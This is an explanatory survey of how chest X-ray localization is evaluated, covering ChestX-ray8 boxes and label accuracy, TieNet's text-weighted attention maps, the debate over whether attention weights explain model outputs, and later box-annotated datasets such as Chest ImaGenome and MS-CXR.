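A match means that a predicted box overlaps one radiologist's box on an image where the disease is supposed to be present. This is evidence for the first claim, that the finding is here. The boxes can also expose a bad method, because a system that regularly boxes the right lung when the nodule is in the left will score low.

The strength of the evidence depends on the threshold and the size of the finding. A box around the whole image always contains the radiologist's box, so its IoBB is the radiologist's box area divided by the image area. For the average infiltration, pneumonia or cardiomegaly box, this ratio is above 0.1, so the whole-image box passes the loose test even though it locates nothing. The 2017 network located these same three diseases best.

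### What the boxes leave out

Only one radiologist drew each box, so ChestX-ray8, unlike CheXlocalize, has no score from a second radiologist to compare a model's score with. An IoU of 0.4 on a hazy infiltration could be a poor result or as good as a second radiologist would get.

The boxes also cover only some of the disease in the images. In ChestX-ray8, 4,017 of the 6,331 images labelled with effusion (63%) also have at least one of the other seven labels. But at most 104 of the 880 boxed images have a second box, so many labelled findings are probably unmarked. One report that Wang and colleagues reprint describes a small effusion and "diffuse small nodules throughout the lungs", which no single rectangle can usefully mark.

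A correct prediction counts as a false positive if the finding has no box. For pneumonia, the 2017 average of 0.9055 false positives corresponds to 891 boxes. Each heatmap gives only about one to three boxes, so these cannot all come from the 120 images with a pneumonia box. Wang and colleagues must also have counted pneumonia predictions on the other boxed images, including any that had pneumonia but were sampled for another disease. Li and colleagues show a similar case within one label. Both lungs are infiltrated but the dataset has a box on only one side, so marking both lowers their network's overlap score.

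Every boxed image has at least one disease, so the boxes cannot show how often a system marks something on a healthy chest. Researchers could count the boxes a system draws on images labelled "no finding", but they would have to trust that label. When Oakden Rayner checked 50 such images, 76% of the labels were right under a lenient rule and 62% under a stricter one.

A rectangle also fits some findings badly. The air in a pneumothorax often forms a thin, curved strip along the edge of the lung. If the strip covers 8,000 pixels and the box around it covers 40,000, four fifths of the box is ordinary lung tissue, and a heatmap that highlights only that tissue scores as well as one that highlights the air.

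Some researchers argue that location has no meaning for diffuse disease. *Radiomics-Guided Global-Local Transformer for Weakly Supervised Pathology Localization in Chest X-Rays* (2022) gives this as the reason the six added labels have no boxes. That seems too strong, because in *VinDr-CXR* (2020), a later dataset from Vietnam, radiologists mark five of the six with boxes as local findings: consolidation, edema, emphysema, fibrosis and pleural thickening.

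The boxes cannot validate the second claim, that a sentence refers to a particular place in the image, because each box has only a disease keyword and the NIH did not release the reports.

### Why a good box is weak evidence about the model

The boxes don't directly show what the model's output depended on. For cardiomegaly, the output can depend on areas outside the box. A heart counts as enlarged relative to the chest, and one of the reprinted reports gives a "ct ratio of 17/30", the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. Measuring that ratio requires the edges of the chest, which lie outside a box around the heart. A heatmap that showed all of this evidence would overlap the box less than one that covered only the heart.

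Wollek and colleagues trained the same type of network at five image resolutions and also found that the box score could fall without a loss in classification performance. At 256 pixels a side, the network's boxes matched 96% of the cardiomegaly boxes at an IoU of at least 0.1. At 1,024 pixels, they matched 54%, because the heatmaps were in the right area but covered only parts of the heart. The AUC was practically the same, 0.906 at 256 pixels and 0.908 at 1,024.

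For nodules, the results went the other way. At 256 pixels the network located none of the 18 nodules, yet its AUC was 0.761, well above chance. Wollek and colleagues conclude that low resolution makes the network learn spurious features, and they found heatmaps that peaked in the wrong places. They may be right, but they also note that the IoU threshold penalises large boxes. The network reduces its input 32 times, so at 256 pixels its final grid is only 8 by 8. A hot area of two by two positions covers 65,536 pixels of the full-size image, nearly 12 times the area of the average nodule box, so its IoU with that box cannot exceed 0.09 even if it is centred on the nodule.

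### A box that ignores the image

A program that ignores the image and always draws the same box over the middle of the chest would probably do well on cardiomegaly, because the heart is large and hardly changes place. The average cardiomegaly box has the area of a square 429 pixels wide, and a fixed square of that size still has an IoU above 0.5 if it is off by 78 pixels both horizontally and vertically. For the average nodule box, which is 74 pixels wide, the limit is 13 pixels. Nodules can also be almost anywhere in the lungs, so a modest score for them is more impressive than it looks.

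Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran a check of this kind on two other chest X-ray datasets in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They averaged the radiologists' marks from the training and validation images into a single map, used it as the prediction for every test image, and compared it with eight heatmap methods and a network trained on the marks. They scored each by the area under the precision–recall curve, counting every pixel as a separate yes/no prediction. A perfect score is 1.

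| Method | Pneumonia boxes | Pneumothorax outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Same average map for every image | 0.465 | 0.142 |
| Best of eight heatmap methods (XRAI) | 0.519 | 0.224 |
| Network trained on the marks | 0.596 | 0.404 |

The average map beat seven of the eight methods on pneumonia, and Grad-CAM was not significantly different from the average map on pneumothorax. Arun and colleagues recommend detection or segmentation networks for locating disease.

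A map can also overlap well with the marked region without depending much on the classifier's trained weights. XRAI had the best overlap of the eight methods, but when Arun and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, its maps changed less than the maps for two different images normally differ.

A fixed-box score would be easy to add to any table of ChestX-ray8 results. Without one, a reader cannot tell how much of a cardiomegaly score comes from ordinary anatomy.

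### Why training on the boxes changes the comparison

Wang and colleagues suggested that others could use the boxes for training as well as testing, and many, including Li and colleagues, have trained on them. *CXray-EffDet* trains a detector on the boxes. *Radiomics-Guided Global-Local Transformer for Weakly Supervised Pathology Localization in Chest X-Rays* does not train on them and presents this as a significant difference from competing methods.

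A network trained on some of the boxes learns each disease's usual location and size, which the fixed box also relies on. It may also learn the radiologist's habits, such as how much margin to leave around a nodule. A network trained only on labels cannot learn these habits, but its IoU falls whenever its boxes are looser or tighter than the radiologist's. A higher score for the box-trained network is therefore not evidence that it has a better method for getting regions from labels.

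Scoring methods can also differ. Li and colleagues treat all the highlighted patches as one region, while the 2017 software could draw several boxes, only one of which had to match. A single large region has a lower IoU when part of it is wrong. Li and colleagues say this is why their pneumonia score is slightly below the 2017 score at an IoU above 0.1 (0.60 against 0.63), although theirs is far higher at stricter thresholds.

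The training labels also vary. The 2022 transformer was trained on only the eight diseases that have boxes, and images with only one or more of the other six were labeled as having no finding.

### How accurate are the labels?

A person drew the boxes by looking at the image, but the labels were extracted from the report by software. Wang and colleagues used two programs to find disease names in the findings and impression sections, and combined the results to miss as few as possible. They then removed negated and uncertain mentions with rules based on grammar. In "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", the rules link "clear" to all three diseases, whereas a simple text search might link it only to the first.

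ChestX-ray8 tested its labelling software on 2,435 reports from OpenI, a public collection in which people had already marked the diseases. The first three columns of figures below come from that test, with precision and recall calculated by taking the people's labels as correct. The last two columns are Oakden Rayner's, and give the share of labels that a radiologist confirmed by looking at the X-ray itself.

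| Disease | OpenI reports with the disease | Precision | Recall | Confirmed on the image, lenient rule | Confirmed on the image, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 315 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Cardiomegaly | 345 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Effusion | 153 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Infiltration | 60 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Mass | 15 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
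| Nodule | 106 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Pneumonia | 40 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Pneumothorax | 22 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Overall precision was 90% and recall 91%, but both include the "normal" label, which applied to more than half of the reports. Results for the rarer diseases come from very few reports, such as 15 for mass. For ChestX-ray14, Wang and colleagues updated the labels and had two annotators mark 900 reports from their own hospital, on which precision and recall were both 94%. According to the release notes, label accuracy is above 90%.

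Some errors are visible in the paper itself. Of the eight reports that it reprints with their labels, three do not match:

- A report that describes the lungs as "clear without infiltrate or effusion" has the label infiltration.
- A report that ends "infiltrates and effusions decreasing" has no effusion label.
- A report labelled pneumonia describes infiltrates and consolidation and never uses the word pneumonia.

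The main published critique of the labels is *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), later reprinted in Oakden Rayner's doctoral thesis. For each label, Oakden Rayner looked at 50 random images and checked only whether that label was correct, using two rules. The lenient rule accepted a label if the image could plausibly show the disease, and the stricter rule was closer to clinical practice. Even under the lenient rule, precision for most labels was 10 to 30 points lower than Wang and colleagues had reported.

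Oakden Rayner argues that the software read the reports fairly well, but that the reports describe the images incompletely. A radiologist may write only that nothing has changed since the previous X-ray, or leave out a finding that the referring doctor already knows about, so better text mining would not recover the findings the report omits.

The emphysema and pneumothorax labels had particular problems. In the emphysema sample, 86% of the images showed air under the skin, which is also called emphysema, instead of the lung disease. Among the true pneumothorax cases, 80% had a chest drain, often with no visible air because the treatment had worked. Among the pneumothorax images without a drain, only 60% of the labels were right. Oakden Rayner asks what a model could learn from such labels except "the appearance of chest tubes".

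The box test would not reliably reveal that, because the file does not record tubes and a tube can lie inside the box.

The critique also has limits. One person did the checking, using images that were smaller and had fewer shades of grey than the originals. In these images, the area behind the heart was often plain white. Some labels, especially pneumonia, may have drawn on clinical information not visible on the X-ray. With 50 images per label, a result of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points. The fall for cardiomegaly, from 100% to 70%, is much larger than that margin, but the fall for pneumonia, from 66% to 60%, is smaller.

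Oakden Rayner also cites a separate team that made new labels by looking at the images. The team measured agreement with these labels using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The original labels scored 0.288. Individual radiologists scored higher, between 0.35 and 0.44, but still did not agree closely with the new labels.

The NIH team does not appear to have published a reply. The release notes had already listed incorrect labels and the very small number of boxes as limitations, and encouraged users to share corrected labels and new boxes.

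### Later datasets with boxes

Several groups have since had radiologists mark many more images. In VinDr-CXR, 17 radiologists annotated 18,000 frontal X-rays, according to Matsuo and colleagues. Each of the 15,000 training images has marks from three radiologists working independently, and each of the 3,000 test images has marks that five radiologists agreed on. The radiologists drew boxes for 22 local findings and used six labels for the image as a whole.

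Pneumonia has boxes in ChestX-ray8 but is one of the six whole-image labels in VinDr-CXR, so a method's pneumonia boxes cannot be tested directly on both datasets.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) built its pneumonia dataset from 30,000 of the NIH images, with new annotations by radiologists. Arun and colleagues used 14,863 X-rays from it. Of these, 6,012 had pneumonia, about 50 times the number of pneumonia boxes in ChestX-ray8. Other datasets, such as MS-CXR and PadChest-GR, link boxes to report sentences.

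| Dataset | What radiologists marked | Gap in ChestX-ray8 that it fills |
|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | Boxes for 22 findings on 18,000 adult X-rays, with three readers per training image | Reader disagreement, findings with no box, and images with no finding |
| RSNA pneumonia | Pneumonia boxes on X-rays from the NIH collection | Too few boxes to train a detector, and no images without disease |
| SIIM-ACR pneumothorax, the other dataset that Arun and colleagues used | Outlines of the air, on 2,379 of 10,675 X-rays | Thin findings that a rectangle fits badly |
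| PediCXR | Boxes for abnormalities on 9,125 X-rays of children aged 10 or younger | Few young children |

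## How does TieNet link report words, image regions and disease labels?

In 2018, Wang and colleagues at the NIH trained TieNet (Text-Image Embedding Network) using the radiologists' reports that the ChestX-ray8 release left out. TieNet takes a frontal chest X-ray and produces a written report and 15 scores, one for each of the 14 diseases in ChestX-ray14 and one for "no finding". It also calculates an attention map for each word of the report. Many later report generators display such maps as explanations for the words they produce.

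### How the network writes a report

TieNet starts with ResNet-50, which was also the best network in the 2017 study. Wang and colleagues kept the weights it had learned from everyday photographs and trained only the layers they added. The first of these, a transition layer, produces a 16 by 16 grid, X, with 1,024 numbers at each position. Each position corresponds to a square 64 pixels wide in the full-size image, nearly as wide as the average nodule box in ChestX-ray8.

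A recurrent network then writes the report. It processes one word at a time and passes a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. At step t:

h_t = LSTM([w_t, a_t, X], h_{t−1})

An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a common type of recurrent network. Its hidden state is h_t, and w_t is the current word, represented by 200 numbers. The attention map a_t has one weight for each of the 256 positions. The network multiplies the features at each position by its weight, so a position with a weight near 0 adds almost nothing. The hidden state then determines the next map and the probability that each of about 15,500 words comes next.

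TieNet computes each word's map one step before the word, from the image and the preceding words, so the map doesn't depend on the word itself. After "there is a small left", for example, it has already fixed the map for "effusion".

The image also reaches the hidden state without attention weights, because a separate layer converts the whole grid X into the starting hidden state. The network could therefore detect an enlarged heart at the start and write "cardiomegaly" much later, with an attention map that peaks somewhere else.

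### How TieNet weighs the words

A report of T words produces T hidden states, which form the columns of a matrix H. TieNet assigns weights to them with text attention:

G = softmax(W₂ · tanh(W₁ · H))

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. G has five rows and T columns. Softmax makes the weights in each row positive and scales them to add up to 1, so each row divides weight among the words in a different way.

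Each row of G gives a weighted sum of the hidden states, and the five sums form the matrix M = G · Hᵀ. (The paper prints M = GH, but the matrix sizes match only if H is transposed.) TieNet then takes the largest of the five values in each column of M to form a vector that represents the whole report.

### How the word maps become one map

TieNet reuses the text weights to combine the attention maps. It gives each word the largest of its five weights, and then adds up the maps in proportion:

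g_t = largest value in column t of G

A(x, y) = Σ_t g_t · a_t(x, y)

Wang and colleagues call the next step saliency-weighted global average pooling. It uses the combined map A to reduce each of the 1,024 feature maps to a single number:

p_c = Σ_{x,y} A(x, y) · X(x, y, c)

When TieNet pools image features, it gives more weight to positions that had a high weight while the network was processing a highly weighted word. The earlier ChestX-ray8 network pooled its features without using any text.

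Take an invented report of two words and a grid of 2 by 2 positions:

| | Word weight | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map for "effusion" | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Map for "seen" | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Combined map | | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.61 |

The bottom right value is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.61. A feature with a value of 10 there and 0 elsewhere pools to 6.1, compared with 2.5 for a plain average.

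The word weights in this example add up to 1, but TieNet's need not, because it takes each word's largest weight across the five rows of G. Suppose a second row gives the same words 0.3 and 0.7. The word weights become 0.8 and 0.7, and the combined map becomes 0.255 in three positions and 0.735 in the fourth, a total of 1.5. With five rows, the total can be anywhere from 1 to 5. Combined maps therefore have to be rescaled before they can be compared, which removes any difference in their totals.

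### One map for 15 scores

The last layer takes the pooled image features p and the report's list of numbers, q, and calculates all 15 scores. For label m, before conversion to a probability, the score is

z_m = Σ_c u_mc · p_c + Σ_j v_mj · q_j + b_m

where u, v and b are learned weights. Substituting the formula for p_c turns the image part into

Σ_{x,y} A(x, y) · E_m(x, y), where E_m(x, y) = Σ_c u_mc · X(x, y, c)

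E_m is a class activation map, the kind of heatmap that the 2017 classifier produced for each disease. Each of the 15 labels has its own E_m, but they all share the same A.

In the example above, suppose E is (0, 0, 0, 2) for effusion and (4, 0, 0, 0) for nodule, with the positions in the same order as the table. The image part of the effusion score is 0.61 × 2 = 1.22, and the image part of the nodule score is 0.13 × 4 = 0.52. All the image evidence for the nodule is at the top left, but the combined map peaks at the bottom right, so a reader who used the map to explain the nodule score would look in the wrong place.

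Multiplying A by E_m would give a separate map for each disease, though Wang and colleagues do not do this. Even those maps would leave out the text part of the score, which doesn't pass through A.

### What the training rewards

TieNet trains on images paired with their reports and minimises a joint loss:

L = α · L_C + (1 − α) · L_R

L_C measures errors on the 15 labels, L_R measures how poorly the network predicts each word of the radiologist's report, and α sets the balance between them. L_C weights each disease by (Q − Q_m)/Q, where Q is the number of images and Q_m is the number with that disease. A disease present in 1% of images gets a weight of 0.99 and one present in 20% gets 0.80, so the weighting favours rare diseases only slightly.

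Neither part of the loss includes a location, so training does not penalize a map that covers the wrong lung if the words and labels are correct.

### TieNet does not draw boxes

Agnihotri, Ketabi and colleagues (2022), in *Using Multi-modal Data for Improving Generalizability and Explainability of Disease Classification*, describe TieNet as producing a classification, a short report and a heatmap. They say the heatmap comes from combining the weighted attention maps with the image features. But that step is the pooling formula, which outputs 1,024 numbers with no positions, so its result is not a heatmap.

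The combined map A keeps image positions, so a developer could display it, apply a threshold and draw a box around what remains, but Wang and colleagues did not do this. Their example results show heat maps over words instead, with the highly weighted words of the generated report in darker red next to an unmarked X-ray. They also never scored the image maps against the ChestX-ray8 boxes, although several of them had helped create that dataset. The paper therefore gives no measurement of whether the maps are in the right place.

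### How well it classifies

Wang and colleagues evaluated the disease labels by comparing four kinds of input on three test sets: ChestX-ray14, the 900 hand-labelled reports, and 3,643 images from OpenI. The figures are AUCs averaged over the diseases, with more weight given to diseases with more images.

| Input | ChestX-ray14 | 900 hand-labelled reports | OpenI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only, 2017 network | 0.722 | 0.687 | 0.741 |
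| Image only, TieNet with the report it writes | 0.748 | 0.719 | 0.798 |
| Radiologist's report only | 0.978 | 0.878 | 0.957 |
| Image and radiologist's report | 0.992 | 0.900 | 0.966 |

The models in the first two rows use the same information at test time, so TieNet's gain comes from what it learned from reports in training or from its design. The comparison can't show which, because TieNet differs from the 2017 network in its report writing, text attention, pooling and loss. The gain therefore isn't evidence that the attention maps are good. It also varied by disease. On ChestX-ray14, AUC rose from 0.658 to 0.720 for pneumonia, but only from 0.661 to 0.666 for infiltration, the most common disease.

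When TieNet is given the radiologist's report, the image adds little: the AUC on ChestX-ray14 is 0.978 with the report alone and 0.992 with both. The ChestX-ray14 labels come from software that read these same reports, so a network given the text mostly has to reproduce the software's output. When the hand labels replace the software's, the report-only AUC falls to 0.878. Agnihotri and colleagues warn of circular reasoning when the labels come from the text that the model reads, and they used a dataset in which clinicians had assigned the labels separately.

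Wang and colleagues acknowledge that text is easier to learn from than images, and suggest limiting the text features during training to balance the two. When a version of TieNet also takes the radiologist's report as input, its map is weak evidence of how the model reached its score, since the score could be nearly as accurate without the image.

### The highlighted "effusion"

In one of the paper's examples, the generated report describes lungs that are "clear without focal mass, infiltrate or effusion". The text attention highlights "effusion", but TieNet correctly classifies the image as "no finding". Wang and colleagues call the highlight an error and point out that "effusion" is close to "without".

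The calculation behind the highlight may be correct. The weight applies to the hidden state at "effusion", which the network computes after processing "without". That state can encode the absence of effusion, which helps the network give effusion a low score. The highlight misleads only because the display puts the weight on the word alone.

The same weight also goes into the combined map, so any part of the image with a high weight at "effusion" becomes prominent, even though an absent effusion has no location.

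Another generated report mentions "bilateral pleural effusions", then "no pleural effusion", then "new pleural effusions". The combined map adds up the maps for all three mentions, so it can't show which statement a region belongs to. In a third example, TieNet twice puts a consolidation in the left lung, while the radiologist's report puts it in the right. The 15 labels don't include a side, so this mistake doesn't affect the AUC, and a map over the correct lung would contradict the generated sentence.

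Wang and colleagues also compared the generated reports with the originals using BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences they share. For single words, TieNet scored 0.286 and a standard image-captioning network scored 0.239. They caution that such scores are a poor guide to whether the disease words are right.

### Do attention weights explain the output?

Most of the debate about attention as explanation began with text classifiers that assign attention weights to words, as TieNet's text attention does. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain an output, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing them substantially should change the output.

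For the first test, Jain and Wallace ranked words by attention weight and by gradient, which Grad-CAM also uses. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. With a recurrent network, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the tasks. With a much simpler network that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. They suspect that the rankings agree less with the recurrent network because each of its hidden states can depend on the other words.

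The second test kept the trained network fixed and searched for very different attention weights that gave nearly the same output. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the predicted score stayed at 0.01. The search succeeded for many texts, but usually not for hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes. A few words in those notes strongly indicate diabetes, and shifting weight away from them changed the output. Radiology reports may be similar, since one disease name often determines the label.

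Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first test convincing but objected to the second because Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention provides only one of the possible explanations, so finding another doesn't make it false.

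Their own experiments gave mixed results:

- They replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On a diabetes task, the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, but on a news task it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. If a network does as well without attention, its weights can't explain much.
- They trained whole networks to imitate the original outputs with different weights, and succeeded on some tasks. The new weights were less extreme than those that Jain and Wallace had found.
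- They passed the weights to a simpler network that sees each word separately. On the diabetes task, it scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the imitator's and 0.404 with equal weights.

The last result is good evidence that trained weights contain information about which words are useful, but not that a particular weight caused a particular output. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that the imitators should make anyone looking for one true, faithful explanation cautious. They distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones. Only a faithful explanation supports the claim that the output depended on a region.

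*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful importance scores should prefer attention to saliency methods, which are designed for that purpose. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) give a mathematical reason to doubt that attention weights measure importance. They analyse a one-layer network whose output is a sum of values, each multiplied by an attention weight. The weights are never negative, but a value can be positive, negative or zero, so a word with a large weight can push the output down or have almost no effect.

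TieNet's image score has the same form, with A as the weights and E_m as the values. In the invented example, the bottom right position has a weight of 0.61 but contributes nothing to the nodule score.

### Attention maps on medical images

*Attention Without Grounding* tested models that answer questions about chest X-rays in text by covering patches of the image and recording how the answer changed. For three versions of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, the rank correlation between a patch's attention and its effect on the answer was slightly negative, between −0.05 and −0.17. Attention also matched the radiologist's box less well than it matched a randomly placed box (0.037 against 0.052).

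A fourth model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Covering a patch had almost no effect, so the correlation means little. In the same study, Grad-CAM heatmaps from two ordinary classifiers matched radiologists' outlines much better, so the scoring method probably isn't the only reason for the poor results.

On a second dataset, the correlations for the MedGemma models were slightly positive, at about 0.06. These findings don't transfer directly to TieNet, which has a different architecture, but they do show that a model can answer from the image while its attention map poorly reflects which parts mattered.

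The result of such a test also depends on how the tester removes a patch. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found that the ranking of heatmap methods on breast MRI changed with what replaced the removed patches. Blocking the network's attention to a patch, which leaves the image intact, separated the methods more clearly. The study also notes that some attention maps are not tied to any output class, so they can't show why the network chose one class over another. TieNet's combined map has the same limitation.

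A model may rely on something outside a radiologist's box, so *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) edits the marked region of the X-ray and checks whether the model's prediction changes. Its benchmark keeps only the cases where the prediction changes, so the box marks something the prediction is known to depend on.

### What later systems kept

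The NIH team did not release TieNet's code, so Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, rebuilt it from the paper. They used a larger ResNet with a 14 by 14 grid, trained some layers that TieNet had kept fixed, and added the direction of the X-ray as an input. The TieNet paper doesn't give α, so they chose 0.85. They tested only the reports, comparing disease labels that software extracted from the generated and original texts.

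| Method | Label accuracy, MIMIC-CXR | Label accuracy, OpenI |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt TieNet | 0.848 | 0.902 |
| Always reporting no disease | 0.828 | 0.911 |
| Network that writes reports without seeing the image | 0.803 | 0.914 |

On OpenI, the rebuilt TieNet was less accurate than a method that never reports disease, though accuracy favours that method because most findings are absent in most patients. On MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from a Boston hospital, 47% of the findings that the rebuilt TieNet reported were right, and it reported 36% of the findings in the original reports. The original TieNet may have performed differently.

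Liu and colleagues kept word-by-word attention maps in their report generator and found that after a word such as "no", the map tended to cover everything except the place where the disease would be. They suggest that the network may be checking the rest of the image before ruling the disease out. They did not test this, and the same pattern could appear if the network doesn't need the relevant region to write a routine negative phrase. In either case, a map for "no effusion" can't be read like a map for "effusion".

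Li, Cao and Zhu (2019), in *Vispi*, criticise TieNet for giving radiologists no visual support when they review a report. Their system first classifies the image, then computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for each disease it detects and draws a box around the area where the heatmap exceeds 90% of its peak. An LSTM with attention describes the abnormality, and its only image input is the cropped box, so the abnormal sentence depends on the box in a way that no TieNet sentence does. The normal findings and the disease label come from the whole image.

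Vispi had a higher AUC than TieNet for seven of eight diseases on OpenI, but it was tested on a different and much smaller set of images. The paper shows a box in an example but doesn't measure how accurate its boxes are.

Agnihotri and colleagues describe a later model that uses TieNet's text-weighted map for pooling but writes short statements that name a disease and give its presence, location and severity. Its image-and-report dataset had no disease labels apart from those in the reports, so its developers had to test classification on other images without reports.

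Word-level maps remain common in 2026. *RIHA* (2026) presents attention maps for keywords as validation that its report generator has learned where findings are. *CogRad* (2026) describes its maps as a transparent link between the X-ray and the report, and adds a confidence score for each sentence. Neither a well-placed map nor a confidence score tests whether the generated words depended on the highlighted area.

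*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts radiology reports and offers attention maps along with gradient-based maps for single words, so a user can see one region for "effusion" and another for "left". It warns that the maps do not outline the disease. It also scores them against boxes that radiologists drew for phrases in chest X-ray reports, which was never done for TieNet's maps.

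## Where do pairs of report sentences and image regions come from?

TieNet learned from X-rays and their reports without any record of which sentence described which part of the image. A system that matches each sentence to a box on the image usually needs such a record for training and testing. Radiologists don't normally draw boxes when they write reports, so researchers have to add them afterwards. They have done this with software for hundreds of thousands of images and by hand for a few thousand.

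### Pairs made by software: Chest ImaGenome

Wu, Agu and colleagues (2021), in *Chest ImaGenome Dataset for Clinical Reasoning*, paired report sentences with regions on 242,072 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They used one program for the 217,013 reports and a separate one for the images.

Take a sentence from one of the reports, "Right lung is clear without pneumothorax." The text program works in four steps:

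1. It keeps the sentence because it comes from the findings or impression section.
2. It looks for terms from a dictionary of 271 concepts, which two radiologists compiled, and records whether the sentence affirms or denies each one. Here it denies lung opacity and pneumothorax and affirms "normal".
3. A grammar parser attaches these results to the anatomical region in the same sentence, the right lung.
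4. Rules written by radiologists remove obvious mistakes, such as a lung opacity in the mediastinum, the space between the lungs.

The same report contains the sentence "No pneumothorax identified." It names no region, but the program attaches it to the right lung as well.

The image program draws up to 29 boxes on each X-ray, around regions such as the heart, the collarbones, the lungs and their upper, middle and lower zones. It places them by matching each X-ray to an atlas, a reference chest with the regions already marked. About 7% of the boxes were too small or missing, so the team corrected the boxes on 1,071 images by hand and trained an object detector on the corrected images. They also annotated 303 images that lacked a box for the lungs or mediastinum.

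On the example sentence's X-ray, the box for the right upper lung zone starts 395 pixels from the left edge and 532 from the top, and measures 860 by 736 pixels. The patient's right lung is on the left of the image. The software pairs the sentence with a separate box for the right lung.

The box surrounds the anatomy, and the dataset has no coordinates for the finding. A sentence reporting a nodule in the right upper lung would be paired with a box around that whole zone. In the example, the zone covers about 7% of the image after padding to a square, while the average nodule box in ChestX-ray8 covers 0.5%. Even a perfect box around a nodule of that size would have an IoU of only about 0.07 with the zone. A Chest ImaGenome pair is therefore reasonable evidence that the sentence refers to the region, but it gives little evidence of where in the region the finding is. The same limit applies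 to RGRG, which learns from these pairs.

### What doctors found when they checked 500 patients

Wu and colleagues call the automatic annotations silver and the ones doctors checked gold. For the gold set, they randomly chose 500 patients with at least two X-rays. Doctors reviewed the software's reading of each patient's first report, the second report's comparisons with the earlier X-ray, and the boxes on both images.

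| What the doctors checked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Region–finding relations, such as "right lung, no pneumothorax" | 0.938 | 0.939 |
| Comparisons with an earlier X-ray, such as "left lung, edema, improved" | 0.832 | 0.762 |

These figures count only the last statement in a report about each combination of region and finding. Some MIMIC-CXR reports include a trainee's preliminary reading, and the senior radiologist's final version may differ from it.

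Most of the false positives were left–right errors. The software processes one sentence at a time. If a radiologist writes "Small left effusion. Adjacent atelectasis.", the second sentence doesn't name a side, so the software can attach the atelectasis to the wrong lung or to both. Comparisons are even harder because they often depend on other sentences or on the earlier report. The software's recall for comparisons was only 0.590 when its annotations were compared with the doctors' sentence by sentence.

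Accuracy also varied by region, with F1 scores for relations of 0.966 for the heart, 0.811 for the left upper lung zone and 0.615 for the right collarbone.

All these scores compare the software's output with the report text. If the radiologist missed a finding or put it in the wrong lung, the gold set has the same mistake. Wu and colleagues also found short reports that mention a finding only as "no change from previous", the same gap Oakden Rayner described for ChestX-ray14.

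The automatic boxes' measured accuracy was very high, partly because doctors made the gold boxes by correcting the automatic ones. For the left lung, the average IoU between the automatic and gold boxes was 0.976, and doctors had corrected 9.9% of the boxes. They changed a box only if they disagreed with it, so the boxes they left alone match almost perfectly by construction. If all the untouched boxes had an IoU of 1, the corrected left-lung boxes averaged about 0.76. The same calculation gives about 0.26 for the left costophrenic angle, the lower corner of the lung where small effusions collect.

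### Radiologists box a phrase: MS-CXR

In *Making the Most of Text Semantics to Improve Biomedical Vision–Language Processing*, Boecking, Usuyama and colleagues (2022) wanted to test whether a model could find the image area that a phrase describes, a task called phrase grounding. Chest ImaGenome's gold set did not suit them because its boxes mark anatomy and its sentences had not been selected for this task, so they made their own set, MS-CXR, from MIMIC-CXR images.

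One of its phrases is "patchy consolidation of the right lung base". To find such phrases, the team extracted sentences from reports and dictations, then used CheXbert, a language model that labels report text with diseases, to keep those about one of eight findings. Most of the images already had marks from earlier projects, including the ellipses from the eye-tracking recordings. A radiologist checked each mark against its phrase and accepted it, corrected it or rejected the pair. If an image had no mark, the radiologist drew new boxes.

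The finished box surrounds the consolidation itself. For the same phrase, the Chest ImaGenome software would probably supply a box around the whole right lower lung zone.

The 2022 paper reports 1,153 pairs on 1,047 images. The current release, which Boecking, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) describe in *MS-CXR*, has 1,162 pairs, 136 of them with boxes drawn from scratch. Of the nine extra pairs, eight are for pneumothorax and one is for lung opacity, but the only change mentioned in the release notes is a recommended split of patients into training, validation and test sets.

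The number of pairs per finding ranges from 46 for edema to 333 for cardiomegaly, although both descriptions say that the eight findings have roughly equal numbers. Cardiomegaly and pneumothorax make up half of the pairs. An average over all pairs therefore gives a lot of weight to enlarged hearts, which are easy to locate. The recommended test split has 53 pairs for cardiomegaly and eight each for edema and atelectasis.

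The reviewers rejected 222 of the 817 candidate pairs (27%) that software had extracted from reports and dictations, and 53 of the 367 (14%) from an earlier dataset. They excluded a pair if:

- the box was in the wrong place or didn't match the extent of the abnormality
- the phrase covered unrelated abnormalities in different parts of the lungs
- the phrase could be understood only with an earlier X-ray
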